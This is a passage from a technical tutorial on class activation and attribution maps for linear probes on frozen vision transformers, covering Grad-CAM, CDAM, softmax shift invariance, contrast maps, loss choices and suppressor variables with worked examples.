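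For CLIP, a sum over the last four attention layers captures most of what separates the classes, and a map of the last layer alone may miss much of it. I would not assume the same number of layers suits a probe on DINOv2 without measuring it. The averages keep each layer's constant part, so these results show that the MLPs' variation between images matters little for accuracy. The MLP term in a single logit could still be large.

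The summed maps locate objects well. On 4,276 ImageNet images with human-drawn masks, the thresholded maps had a mean overlap with the masks (intersection over union) of 54.5%, against 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 43.8% for raw attention. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes before thresholding, so the 54.5% is not the result of the decomposition alone, and it measures only localisation. The method needs ordinary global attention. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that it does not carry over directly to transformers with window or grid attention.

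### Grad-CAM one step earlier

Grad-CAM at the output of the last block's first layer norm is no longer blank, but unlike the contributions above, it ignores how much attention each patch received. With a single head and the attention weights held fixed, the gradient at patch $i$ is $\alpha_i W^\top u$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the patches, which removes the differences in $\alpha_i$, so the map is proportional to $u^\top W x_i$, the $w$·value column of the table.

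In the example the patches' average attention is 0.3, so Grad-CAM before the ReLU gives 0.03, 0.9 and −0.3. Letting the attention weights respond as well changes these values by at most about 0.01. Grad-CAM makes patch 3 a third of patch 2 in magnitude, when it should be a sixth. A fourth patch with no attention and a $w$·value of 5 would be the brightest in the map despite contributing nothing. With several heads, Grad-CAM keeps each head's average attention to the patches but still loses how that attention is distributed among them.

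HiResCAM avoids the averaging by multiplying the gradient by the token at each position. With attention held fixed, this gives 0.06, 0.6 and −0.1, which are the direct contributions.

### Gradient times token: CDAM

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, built their method on this product and let the gradient flow through the attention weights too. Their class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) gives token $T_i$ the score

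$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $f_c$ is the class logit and $T_i$ is the token that enters the last attention layer. They demonstrated it on a linear classifier for ImageNet with 77.0% accuracy, trained on the class token of a frozen DINO encoder (the predecessor of DINOv2) with 8-pixel patches. The score is a first-order estimate, which would be exact if the logit were linear in the tokens. It covers the probe and the last transformer block, and no more of the encoder than that.

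For one head, with the MLP and the final norm held fixed and any key and value biases left out, the product works out as

$$S_i = \alpha_i \big[\, p_i + \ell_i\,(p_i - \bar p) \,\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the dot product of $w$ and the token's value vector, $\bar p$ is the attention-weighted average of these products over all tokens, and $\ell_i$ is the attention score before the softmax. The first term is the token's direct contribution. The second estimates the effect of the attention it draws away from other tokens. Both terms contain the factor $\alpha_i$, which is consistent with Brocki and colleagues' observation that tokens with no attention also get a CDAM score of zero.

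The second term can dominate. Attention scores of 1.79, 0.69 and 0 for the patches, and 0 for the class token, produce the weights in the example. The average $\bar p$ is 0.6, and the patches' scores are −0.48, 0.93 and −0.10. Patch 1 has changed from slight evidence for the class to strong evidence against it. Blocking the patch gives a result with the same sign, so CDAM is not wrong here, but it would be a mistake to read the map as a list of contributions. The map also depends on the overall level of the attention scores, which has no effect on the model's output. Adding 1 to all four attention scores while keeping the values the same would leave the softmax weights and the logit unchanged, but the map would become −0.78, 1.41 and −0.26.

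Brocki and colleagues found that using the tokens after the layer norm works far better than using them before it. The probable reason is that stretching a raw patch token does not change the logit, so the token's product with its gradient is practically zero. Grad-CAM values cancel for the same reason when a layer norm follows the average. Min-max scaling can turn these near-zero values into a vivid map.

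They also proposed two averaged versions. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the tokens 50 times and averages the resulting maps. Integrated CDAM averages the gradients along a path from all-zero tokens to the actual ones. Its scores add up to the difference between the logits at the two ends of the path, within the error of a 50-step approximation. To compare methods, they took 1,000 ImageNet images that contain several objects and blurred the pixels in order of map value, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest. Fidelity is the area between the two resulting logit curves. Box sensitivity measures how well the sum of the map values in a randomly placed square predicts the change in the logit when that square is blurred. The last column gives the drop in fidelity when the map is computed for another object in the image.

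| Map | Fidelity | Box sensitivity | Drop with wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 393 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 8.6 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | 12.2 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 13.0 | 708 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 12.4 | 823 |

Plain CDAM and Grad-CAM have about the same fidelity, but CDAM does better on box sensitivity. CDAM's drop of 739 exceeds its fidelity of 632, so the wrong object's map ranked the pixels partly in reverse, as expected if evidence for one object counts against the other. The attention map is useless for telling the objects apart. Smooth CDAM's lead is partly due to tuning, because Brocki and colleagues chose its noise level by performance on 200 validation images. On a random sample of ImageNet images, a method that propagates relevance through all layers had higher fidelity than Smooth CDAM.

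For a class-token probe, I would start with the direct contributions, because they can be checked by summing them and are easy to interpret. CDAM is a reasonable second map for seeing how the score responds to a token, including through attention.

### Class token joined to averaged patches

When a probe reads both the class token and the averaged patch tokens, as in the DINOv2 classifier code, its logit is the sum of a class-token term, a patch term and the bias. Grad-CAM at the final patch tokens omits the class-token term. The map still looks normal because the gradient there is $w_{\text{patch}}/N$ rather than zero.

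Suppose the class-token term is 2.0, the patch term 0.8 and the bias 0.2, for a logit of 3.0. The exact patch map accounts for 27% of the logit and the class token for 67%. Splitting the last attention step can attribute some of the class-token term to patches. If it attributes 0.56, as in the earlier example, the two maps together account for 1.36, or 45% of the logit. I would print the maps side by side rather than add them, because the first describes the final patch tokens and the second describes the tokens one block earlier. A patch can be positive in one map and negative in the other.

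As with standardised features, the shares depend on the baseline. If the class-token term averages 1.5 over the training images and the patch term averages 0.1, this image is above average by 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The patches therefore account for more of the difference between this image and an average one, although the class token contributes most of the logit. A report should give both shares and name the baseline.

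Which half matters more depends on the encoder. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* reports results for separate probes on the class token and the patch average. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the class token did better for DINOv2 (87.5% against 75.1%), while the patch average did better for BEiT (76.4% against 57.3%). The paper reports the same contrast on the bird dataset CUB. These accuracies don't show how a joint probe divides its weights between the two halves. Only splitting its logits shows that.

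### Attention-pooling probes

An attention-pooling probe learns a query of its own and uses it to weight the patch tokens. In its simplest form, the logit is

$$s = \sum_i a_i\, w^\top V z_i + b$$

where $V$ is a learned value map and the weights $a_i$ come from a softmax and add up to one. Each patch contributes $a_i\, w^\top V z_i$, and these contributions plus the bias equal the logit. Unlike the last block of the encoder, this readout has no class-token stream or MLP to account for, unless the designer has added them. With several heads, one sums over heads at each position. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes out this sum over heads and tokens for the attention pooling in CLIP's convolutional encoders, where one of the pooled tokens is a class token without a place in the grid. Its contribution has to be reported as a number beside the map.

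The map is exact for the weights computed from the image. Changing a patch token also changes the weights of all the other tokens, so Grad-CAM and gradient times token differ from the contributions for the same reasons as in the last attention step.

Attention pooling can recover much of the accuracy that plain averaging loses. With a frozen masked autoencoder on ImageNet, *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* reports 67.7% accuracy for attention pooling, 58.1% for the patch average and 56.7% for the class token. If a class-token probe isn't essential, training an attention-pooling probe instead avoids most of the difficulties described so far.

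The paper's own probe, SSMProbe, sorts the patches into a learned order and reads them with a linear recurrence whose coefficients depend only on a patch's place in that order. Once the order is fixed, the logit is again a sum of one term per patch. SSMProbe reached 70.3% in the same ImageNet experiment. On CUB with DINOv2 features, it reached 82.3%, well above the patch average but below the class token. So the patch tokens hold considerably more usable information about the species than their average does.

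A picture of SSMProbe's order shows which patches come first. For DINOv2, 58.8% of the first 20 patches fell on the bird, against 31.8% for a baseline that uses only the positions the probe tends to favour. These figures measure where the selected patches lie. The picture is not yet a contribution map, because how much each patch adds to a logit also depends on its coefficient and content.

### How papers choose and report a map

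Published work rarely settles these choices, according to Wall and colleagues' audit of August 2026. They searched Google Scholar in April 2026, kept papers from major computer-vision and machine-learning venues and from the journal IEEE Access, and read the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer.

| What the paper cited or explained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
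| A justification, or earlier work it explicitly followed | 26 |
| Work on transformers, without stating that it used that method | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row used 13 different adaptations, so even careful authors did not agree on a standard. These counts cover only what the papers cited or explained. A paper in the first row may have used a sensible layer without mentioning it, and the audit does not show how many maps were wrong. In 135 papers the map was only an illustration, but 23 used it inside a larger method and 17 used it for quantitative analysis. In both of these uses, an unstated choice can affect the results.

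Wall and colleagues identify six tensors in each block that could serve as the feature map, from the normalised tokens and the attention weights to the output of the whole block. For each tensor, the channel weights can come from the class token's gradient or the patches' average gradient. With raw attention as a further option, that makes 13 maps per block and 156 over the 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16, which fits their count of "well over 100". Some of these maps are blank, and the total does not include choices such as whether to apply the ReLU before or after combining heads.

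They drew these maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some were bright on the dog, others on its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. One image isn't enough to tell which layer is best, but these differences show how much an author can change the figure by choosing the layer. If the layer is chosen because its map covers the dog, the figure is poor evidence that the classifier relied on the dog. It is better to choose the layer before looking at any maps, or to show maps from several layers.

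Even a specialist's description can leave it unclear which tensor was used. Brocki and colleagues say their Grad-CAM baseline propagates gradients back to the outputs of the final attention layer. Taken literally, this would give zero gradients at every patch, yet the baseline scored well, so they presumably used an earlier tensor.

### What a paper must state

For someone else to reproduce the map, a paper has to give:

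- the encoder, its input size and the probe's readout, including any normalisation or standardisation between them;
- the exact tensor and block, and whether the tokens come from before or after the layer norm;
- the quantity that the map explains, usually the logit of a named class, and whether any gradient starts before or after the softmax;
- the formula at each position, with the order in which it combines channels, heads and layers;
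- what happens to the class token and to any register tokens;
- the ReLU, scaling, enlargement and colour limits.

Wall and colleagues ask for most of these. For a class-token probe I would add the logit, the part of it that the map covers, and the quantities held fixed. All of this fits into a caption of ordinary length:

"The linear probe reads the class token of a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B/14 without registers, with a 224-pixel input. The map shows each patch's direct contribution to the 'boat' logit through the attention step of block 12, computed from the tokens after the block's first layer norm and summed over heads. Attention weights, MLP output and final-norm statistics are held at their values for this image. The 16 by 16 grid is enlarged by nearest-neighbour interpolation, with no ReLU and colour limits of ±0.6. The logit is 2.0, of which the patches contribute 0.56."

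## How the probe's training changes the map

Two linear probes on the same frozen encoder can give every image the same class probabilities and still have different maps. The sum check does not detect this, because each map adds up to its own probe's logit. The maps differ because the probes' weights differ, and training often does not fully determine those weights.

### Softmax shift invariance

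A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number $\delta$ to all of them multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^\delta$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_c+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+\delta}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Adding one vector $d$ to every class's weights in a linear probe raises every logit by $d^\top h$, which varies between images but not between classes. If the probe averages the patch tokens, every class's map gains $d^\top z_i/N$ at token $i$. The direct contributions for a class-token probe change in a similar way, because they are also linear in the weights.

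Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) described the general case in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any single function of the image to all of a network's logits leaves the loss unchanged but adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each logit. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", although Grad-CAM and many other methods start from a single logit.

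In the four-token example, class A keeps its weights of (1, −0.5), now without a bias, and a second class B has weights of (0, −0.5). The shift is $d = (-1, 1.5)$.

| Token | A before | A after | B before | B after | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean (logit) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

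The shift leaves class A's probability at 0.731 but changes its map. The first token dominates the original map and contributes nothing to the new one, while the third changes from evidence against A to evidence for it, tied for the strongest. In the maps, only the difference between the two classes, shown in the last column, stays the same.

With real encoders the freedom is much larger. If the 196 patch tokens of an image are linearly independent, which their 768 dimensions allow, some $d$ produces any 196 values one likes, so one could draw any map at all for one class on one image without changing a single probability on any image. (The same $d$ then also alters the maps of all other images, so one cannot choose those freely too.)

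*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a related manipulation on a convolutional network. The altered network adds the same term to all its logits, and this term depends strongly on one corner of the last feature grid. Grad-CAM computed from the logits then gave a wrong heatmap for a soccer ball, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities did not change. A probe on averaged tokens treats all positions alike, so it can't be manipulated in this way, but the shift by $d$ is still possible.

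These are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training need not produce a large shift. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, the gradient for class $c$'s weights is $(p_c - t_c)h$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the weight vectors. If the weights start at zero, their average stays zero. A random start generally gives a nonzero average that training leaves in place, which is small with a thousand classes but may matter with two.

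Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, pulls the average weight vector across classes to zero, because removing a shared vector lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The Adam optimiser can undo this because it rescales the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer cancel and the average can drift. Comparing the length of a finished probe's average weight vector with that of a typical class's weight vector shows whether the probe has this problem.

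### Contrast maps and centred weights

A contrast map uses the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so any shift shared by both cancels. In the example, $w_A - w_B = (1, 0)$, and the map is 4, 2, 0 and −2 for both probes. Positive values favour A and negative values favour B. The mean of the map is the difference between the two logits, apart from any difference in bias.

The contrast map is the right one for explaining why a probe chose one bird species over another, or why it confused two of them. It does not show everything that supports class A. For example, two dog breeds may both get most of their score from the dog's body. Their contrast map is then nearly blank there, even though the body separates both breeds from "boat".

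If there is no obvious rival class, one can centre the weights by subtracting the average weight vector of all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde w_c = w_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k w_k$$

The centred map is the average of the class's contrast maps against every class, including itself, for which the contrast is zero everywhere. In the two-class example its values are 2, 1, 0 and −1, half those of the contrast map. With a thousand classes, most of the classes in the average have nothing to do with the image, so centring removes the shared vector but the map shows little about what separates the class from its close competitors.

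Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), proposed weighting the rivals by their probabilities. Their weighted contrast replaces $w_c$ with

$$w_c - \sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k w_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

They proved that for many gradient methods this gives the same map, up to scale, as differentiating the probability instead of the logit. For averaged patch tokens, the scale is $p_c(1-p_c)/N$, and its numerator falls from 0.197 at a probability of 0.731 to 0.001 at 0.999. Differentiating the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, removes the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$. The contributions, including the biases, then sum to the log-odds plus the entropy of the $\alpha_k$, so they equal the log-odds only when there is a single rival.

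| Question | Weights for the map |
|---|---|
| Why A and not B? | $w_A - w_B$ |
| Why A and not the average class? | Centred $w_A$ |
| Why does A have this softmax probability? | Weighted contrast |
| What raises A's own sigmoid score? | $w_A$ |

The last row applies to probes that score each class with a separate sigmoid, without comparing classes. A two-class softmax probe is equivalent to a single sigmoid with weights $w_A - w_B$, so its natural map is the contrast map.

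The choice between logits and probabilities also affects published comparisons of attribution methods. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM methods tended to do better when applied to probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. A ranking that uses only one of the two may therefore favour some methods.

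As with a single class's map, standardising the tokens still moves the zero point of a contrast map.

### How contrast maps perform

Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. A convolutional network gave that species a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. When they blurred the regions that Grad-CAM marked as negative for the albatross, its probability should have risen, but it fell to 0.013. Blurring the regions marked as negative by the weighted contrast map raised it to 0.835.

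Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, largely confirmed this on bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions with positive values for that second class and blurred the rest. The second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. They considered such an advantage unsurprising, because the test measures probabilities and the contrast map is built from them. When one class dominated, keeping the positive regions worked about equally well for that class with either map (0.981 and 0.979).

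They also tried a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on photographs of food. Most of its Grad-CAM maps looked unrelated to the image, and subtracting a rival class added detail mainly to the few that looked sensible. The subtraction cannot fix a map computed from an unsuitable layer.

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested contrast on linear probes with frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. One example is a blue grosbeak, a bird whose body resembles a grandala's. Grad-CAM gave nearly the same map for both classes, but the contrast map moved to the wings, where the two species differ. To measure this over whole datasets, they masked the top 5% of pixels and recorded the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's. The table shows their results for DINOv2, with localisation measured as the share of the map inside the object's box.

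| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Localisation, Grad-CAM | Localisation, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Cars | 0.222 | 0.243 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
| Aircraft | 0.242 | 0.270 | 0.561 | 0.586 |

The two methods practically tied on the ordinary deletion test, which follows only the target class. The relative drop favours contrast maps because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, comparing against the second prediction directly optimises that measure. The results support using contrast maps to tell similar classes apart, but give little reason to prefer them for explaining the target class alone.

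By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only part of the rival's weights, $w_A - 0.6\,w_B$, and averages over the three most similar classes. A shared vector cancels completely only if the factor is 1. At 0.6, two fifths of it remains, so the shift still changes the example map from 4, 1.6, −0.4 and −2 to 2.4, 2, 0.8 and −1.2. Using the full difference, $w_A - w_B$, removes the ambiguity.

The subtraction also has to come before the ReLU. After the shift, applying the ReLU to each map separately gives 0, 2, 2, 0 for A and 0, 0, 2, 2 for B. Their difference is 0, 2, 0, −2, so the first token gets a value of 0 even though it is the strongest evidence for A over B.

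### Cross-entropy against binary cross-entropy

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) trains a separate sigmoid for each class. Adding the same amount to every logit changes these probabilities, so the loss is not shift-invariant. BCE also penalises a positive logit for any absent class, which discourages weights on features that many classes share. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) expected this to make positive contributions more class-specific.

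They froze encoders with several kinds of pretraining, trained one probe with cross-entropy and another with BCE, and compared the resulting maps. Their main test used a grid of nine images, each from a different class. For each class, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the correct cell, so a map that spreads them evenly over the grid scores 11.1%.

Two softmax probes, constructed to show how much shift invariance matters for this score, made identical predictions but scored 65.7% and 11.9%. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network layer by layer.

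BCE-trained probes scored much higher on many of the tests. With LRP on a ResNet-50, the score rose from 52% to 92% for DINO pretraining and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. On vision transformers the gains were smaller and depended on the attribution method. The table gives the gain in percentage points and the probe's ImageNet accuracy for a ViT-B/16.

| Pretraining | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, BCE | CausalX gain | CGW1 gain | Rollout gain |
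|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 73.2% | 72.8% | +0.7 | +15.7 | +0.4 |
| DINO | 77.2% | 77.6% | +5.3 | +11.7 | +4.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 75.1% | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.3 |

CausalX estimates the effect of interventions on the input, CGW1 propagates relevance through the attention layers, and rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The rollout scores differ between the two losses, which is puzzling because rollout, as the paper describes it, uses neither the class nor the probe, so its map on a frozen encoder should stay the same. Gairola and colleagues picked the grids separately for each model, which could account for some of the differences. But the rollout scores also changed by up to 1.5 points on ordinary images with bounding boxes, which suggests that the implementation depended on the probe in some way. Gains of a few points in the other columns also warrant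 some caution.

The improvement is also smaller on ordinary ImageNet images than on the artificial grids. For CGW1, the share of positive values inside the object's box rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points across objects of all sizes, and by 1.5 to 2.3 points for objects covering less than a quarter of the image.

BCE did not consistently improve Grad-CAM's grid scores on conventional ResNet-50 encoders with self-supervised pretraining, though it raised the score from 16% to 42% on a supervised ResNet-50. Gairola and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders may make Grad-CAM highlight background regions. Their vision transformer results do not include Grad-CAM, so the large gains for other methods do not guarantee that a CAM from a BCE-trained probe on DINOv2 will localise better.

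The same experiments also tested probes with two or three layers. The best results came from B-cos layers, which scale each output by how well the input aligns with the weights. On a conventional DINO ResNet-50, going from a linear probe to three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the grid score of integrated gradients from 70% to 89%. Ordinary multi-layer probes also raised accuracy, but their grid scores on ImageNet often fell. On COCO, a dataset with several labels per image, ordinary layers also improved localisation, except with Grad-CAM. Multi-layer probes lack the simple decomposition of a linear probe, so using one to improve localisation means giving up the exact map.

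### Does better localisation mean a truer map?

Probes can get different grid scores even when their predictions depend on the same things. The two equivalent probes make the same predictions on every image, yet they score 65.7% and 11.9%. The grid score counts only positive values, and a shift changes which values are positive. If the first token in the four-token example were the correct cell, the score for class A would be 80% before the shift and 0% after it.

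A BCE-trained probe, however, is a different classifier. Its weights may put less emphasis on features that many classes share, which would concentrate the evidence itself more on the object. With averaged patch tokens, each map is exact for its own probe, so neither is more accurate than the other.

Two further comparisons would help to separate these explanations. The first is to centre the cross-entropy weights before drawing the maps. Gairola and colleagues trained their probes with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing kept the shared vector near zero. If centring removes most of the difference between the maps, the shared vector was its main cause. The second is to mask the same image regions for both probes and compare how their predictions change. If masking the background affects the BCE-trained probe less, the two probes use different evidence.

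Gairola and colleagues ran a masking test that removed the pixels each map ranked lowest. For LRP maps, predictions were more stable when the probe was trained with BCE. Results were mixed for other methods on conventional ResNet-50 encoders. This is some evidence that BCE improves LRP maps, but much weaker evidence that it improves attribution maps in general.

BCE makes sense when several labels can be true at once, or when users need a separate score for each class. A tidier map is not a good enough reason to retrain a softmax probe that is already in use.

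### Weight decay with correlated features

BCE removes the ambiguity that all classes share, but a single class's weights can still be ambiguous when features are correlated. In the four-token example the average token is (1, 1). Suppose that the two features have equal averages in every image, although they differ from token to token. The logit then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so every probe in this table makes the same predictions:

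| Weights | Sum of squares | Products at the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 4, 1, −1, −2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2, 1, 0, −1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 | 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 |

Weight decay selects the last row, because it has the smallest sum of squares. If the first feature responded to hulls and the second to water, that row's map would show both, even though a probe that used only one of the features would predict equally well. The other common penalty, on absolute values, is the same for the last three rows. A contrast map doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the weights of one class can change while those of the other stay the same.

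Features are rarely correlated this perfectly, so some division of the weights usually fits the data best, and the strength of the penalty determines how far the probe departs from it. With a small dataset, however, different weights can again give exactly the same training loss. For example, with 300 training images and 768 features, the pooled vectors span at most 300 dimensions, and the training loss does not constrain the weights in the remaining directions. Those weights still affect the map because individual patch tokens can vary in those directions.

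Standardising the features can also change the map. Without a penalty, a probe that has reached the minimum of its loss makes the same predictions on standardised and raw features. With weight decay, a feature with small raw values needs a large weight and so incurs a large penalty, unless the features are standardised. Probes trained on raw and standardised features can therefore rely on the features to different degrees, and their maps may differ by more than a choice of baseline.

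### Suppressor variables

A probe can also give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the class. Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed this with two features, following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). Let $q$ be the signal that identifies the class and $\eta$ noise unrelated to it:

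$$x_1 = q + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = q$. On its own, $x_2$ does not predict the class. The probe uses it only to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

An invented photograph shows how this affects a map. Suppose sun glare weakens a hull feature at every position, while a second feature responds to glare only where the sun is. The noise now enters the first feature with a minus sign, so $x_1 = q - \eta$, and the right weights are (1, 1). Let the hull token be (3, 0), the sun token (−1, 4) and two other tokens (−1, 0) each. The tokens' products with the weights are 3, 3, −1 and −1, and the logit is 1.

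The map gives the sun and the hull equal importance, although photographs with boats in this invented dataset have no more glare than those without. The map describes the probe correctly, since setting the sun token to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0.25. But it would be wrong to infer that the sun is a sign of a boat.

Whether crediting a suppressor is a fault depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on a model's decision from a statistical relation to the target. A suppressor influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that for linear models, gradient methods and LRP reduce to the weight vector, so they credit suppressors as well. A class activation map uses the same weights, so replacing it with one of those methods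 at the probe would not stop suppressors from being credited.

Weight decay changes how strongly a suppressor appears. If $q$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1, a least-squares probe has weights of (1, 1) without a penalty and (0.4, 0.2) with a penalty of 1 on the squared weights. In the glare photograph, the products at the hull and the sun change from 3 and 3 to 1.2 and 0.4, so the hull now looks three times as important as the sun, although the image and encoder are the same. This two-feature example shows that the effect is possible, but not how common suppressors are in vision transformer features.

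### What an activation pattern answers

Haufe and colleagues proposed converting a linear model's weights into an activation pattern, which describes how the features vary with the model's output. For a single output, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as

$$a = \Sigma w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the glare example,

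$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula removes the suppressor. With several outputs, it also multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix, as in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, a study that decoded speech from brain activity.

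Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one feature and the probe's score. The pattern therefore shows which features tend to be higher in images with a higher score. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* points out that this covariance is with the predicted target rather than the actual one. If a probe has learned to recognise boats by water, its pattern will contain water whether or not water is a reliable sign of boats elsewhere.

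The pattern does not show which features the score depends on, because a feature with zero weight gets a positive entry if it is correlated with a feature that the probe uses. In the weight-decay example, all four probes have the same scores on every image, so they also have the same pattern. It can help find what those probes have in common, but it can't distinguish them. Softmax shift invariance also affects the pattern, so for a softmax probe one should compute it from centred or contrasted logits.

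You can draw a second map by using $a$ in place of $w$ at each token. In the glare photograph this gives 3, −1, −1 and −1, which singles out the hull. The mean of these values is 0 but the logit is 1, so this map does not decompose the score. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* similarly recommends transformed weights for interpretation and not for prediction. A caption should call this a pattern map and name the dataset used for the covariance, since a different set of images can give a different pattern.

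To compute the pattern, one can run the probe on a set of images and calculate the covariance of each pooled feature with the score, without computing the full covariance matrix. The calculation should use pooled vectors because the probe was trained on them, and individual tokens may have different correlations.

### Training choices and a stability check

For a softmax probe, applying a little weight decay and centring the weights removes the arbitrary vector shared by all classes, with almost no drawback. Researchers should choose the loss to suit the classification task and the penalty by validation accuracy, and fix both before looking at the maps. Papers should report the optimiser and the penalty, since either can change the maps.

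Training several probes shows how much of a map depends on these choices:

1. Select three or more penalty strengths whose validation accuracy is within about a point of the best.
2. For each strength, train five probes with different random seeds, each on a fresh random sample of the training images.
3. On a fixed set of test images, compare the probes' predictions.
4. Draw the same contrast or centred map for every probe, and compare the signed values by their correlation and by the overlap of the top 10% of patches.

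Changing only the starting weights is a weak test because, with weight decay, a linear probe's loss has a single minimum. Differences between seeds therefore mainly show that training stopped too early. Retraining the probe on resampled images also shows how much the weights depend on the particular images in the dataset.

If the probes' predictions agree but their maps differ, the data don't determine a single map, and showing only one is misleading. It is better to show each patch's average contribution and its spread across probes, and to draw conclusions only from regions whose contribution has the same sign in every probe. If the maps agree closely, the map is a stable product of this encoder and training procedure. Close agreement doesn't rule out suppressors, because every probe may use the same feature to cancel the same noise.

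## Why a bright patch may not be where the evidence is

A class activation map can pass the sum check, stay the same across retrained probes and still be brightest over pixels that have no effect on the score. This can happen because the map is computed from the encoder's final tokens, and by the last layer attention has moved information between positions.

### A two-patch example

Suppose an encoder has a single attention step, an image has two patches, and a probe averages the two final tokens. Patch 1 shows a boat and patch 2 shows empty sky. The dot product of the value vector with the probe's "boat" weights is 10 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2, so all the evidence for "boat" comes from patch 1. Token 1 gives 30% of its attention to patch 1 and 70% to patch 2, while token 2 gives 70% to patch 1 and 30% to patch 2. After the attention step, the dot products are 3 for token 1 and 7 for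 token 2, which average to a logit of 5 if the probe has no bias. Attention has therefore left 30% of the evidence in token 1 and moved 70% to token 2.

| Part of the logit | From the pixels of patch 1 | From the pixels of patch 2 | Total for the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In final token 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| In final token 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total for the pixels | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last column is the exact map, so the map is more than twice as bright over the sky as over the boat. The last row shows the effect of the pixels. If the attention weights stay the same, painting over the boat lowers the logit from 5 to 0, and painting over the sky with something equally uninformative leaves it at 5. Both sets of totals add up to the logit, so both pass the sum check. The map is still right about the tokens, since setting final token 2 to zero lowers the logit by 3.5.

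The example leaves out the residual connection, which keeps each token's old content. With it, the products would be 13 and 7, and the map would be brighter over the boat. Real encoders have this connection, so they tend to keep information in place. The map peaks in the wrong patch only if later layers overwrite a token's content or bring in enough from other tokens, and both can happen at many points in an encoder with 12 to 40 layers. A real encoder also can't be described by a simple table like this one, because its attention weights depend on the image and its MLPs are nonlinear.

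### Bright tokens over dispensable pixels

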